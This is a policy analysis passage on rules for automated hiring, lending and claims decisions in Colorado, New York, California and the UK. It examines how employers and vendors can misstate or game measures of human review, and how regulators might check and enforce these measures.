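The new law also requires a company to explain the tool's role to people it turns down. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the company to explain the role of any human reviewer as well. One model notice tells a rejected job candidate that the employer gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. That statement could be accurate even if the automated score accounts for 94% of the variation in the combined score.

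The department held its hearing on 26 October, where EPIC, a privacy group, asked for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt final rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Crenshaw reports that enforcement will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

### Employers who believe their own paperwork

A report can be wrong even when it is made in good faith. The UK employers who mistook automated hiring decisions for human ones couldn't consistently show the ICO how they had kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when applications piled up. In the regulator's case study, the manager who only glanced at the red applications had been trained to review every score. An inspector who asked for the training materials would receive genuine ones and wrongly conclude that the manager had reviewed every score.

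The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The two sets of employers were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But people may describe their processes more frankly to a survey company than to a regulator.

Vendors can add to the confusion over which tools make decisions. The ICO found earlier that many providers neither designed nor marketed their tools to make decisions, although employers used them that way. Colorado's law gives vendors a reason to keep calling such tools "decision support". A developer must tell customers about a tool's limits and training data only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool to materially influence consequential decisions. The law also exempts a chatbot that nobody markets or intends for such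 decisions, if an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in them. A vendor can write that policy quickly and has little reason to find out whether customers follow it.

### When a high number sells

Companies that sell automation usually want the number to be high. A customer who buys an AI claims system expects to employ fewer people, and Upstart presents its share of fully automated loans as a driver of its profit margin. A firm can even pass off its workers' decisions as the AI's, but it can also raise the number without concealing the workers' role.

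Suppose an insurer's AI system pays 600 of 1,000 claims without involving anyone, staff approve its recommendation on another 300, and staff decide the last 100 themselves. The vendor could advertise that AI handles 90% of claims. The insurer could tell its regulator that 60% had no human sign-off, or 0% if it first added a step where staff click to confirm each of the 600. All three figures would be accurate under some definition.

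Comparing what a company tells different audiences is an easy check, and it exposed a mismatch in Facebook's and Instagram's moderation figures. An inspector can use a gap like that to identify which definition to ask about, though it doesn't prove dishonesty. If a vendor and its customer use the same definition and still disagree, payroll records and contractors' invoices can help show who did the work.

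### The cheapest way to change each count

| What counts | Cheapest way to lower the share | What an outside checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions without a sign-off | Add a confirmation click | Approval times, and the procedure before and after any change |
| New York's rule on weight | Split the score or edit the scoring sheet | Every candidate's scores and final rank |
| California's human involvement | Run a training session and put more documents on the screen | Review times, documents opened, seeded-flaw tests |
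| Colorado's material influence | File other evidence that supports each outcome | Judgements recorded before the reviewer saw the output |
| Choices left open by limits | Write extra limits that rule out nothing | How often the limits blocked or changed an action |
| Automation levels | Describe the work as closely supervised | Work records and a sample that outsiders grade |
| Decisions judged by seeded-flaw tests | Warn reviewers, or plant obvious flaws | The right to plant flaws without notice |

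The definitions near the top are easy to check and to game. A regulator can collect sign-off counts from every lender in the state by automatic upload, while a seeded-flaw test might take an inspector a week at each lender. This difference in effort is another reason to favour narrow wording, since DCWP struggled even to establish which companies had posted the right documents. A broad definition that nobody can enforce may protect applicants less than a narrow one that inspectors apply consistently.

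A regulator could collect simple counts from everyone and test a random few in depth. The less often it inspects, the larger the fine has to be. Suppose a lender pays its officers $40 an hour and saves about $30,000 a year by having them click through 4,500 files instead of reviewing them. With a 5% chance of a thorough inspection each year, a lender that cared only about money would keep doing this unless the fine exceeded about $600,000.
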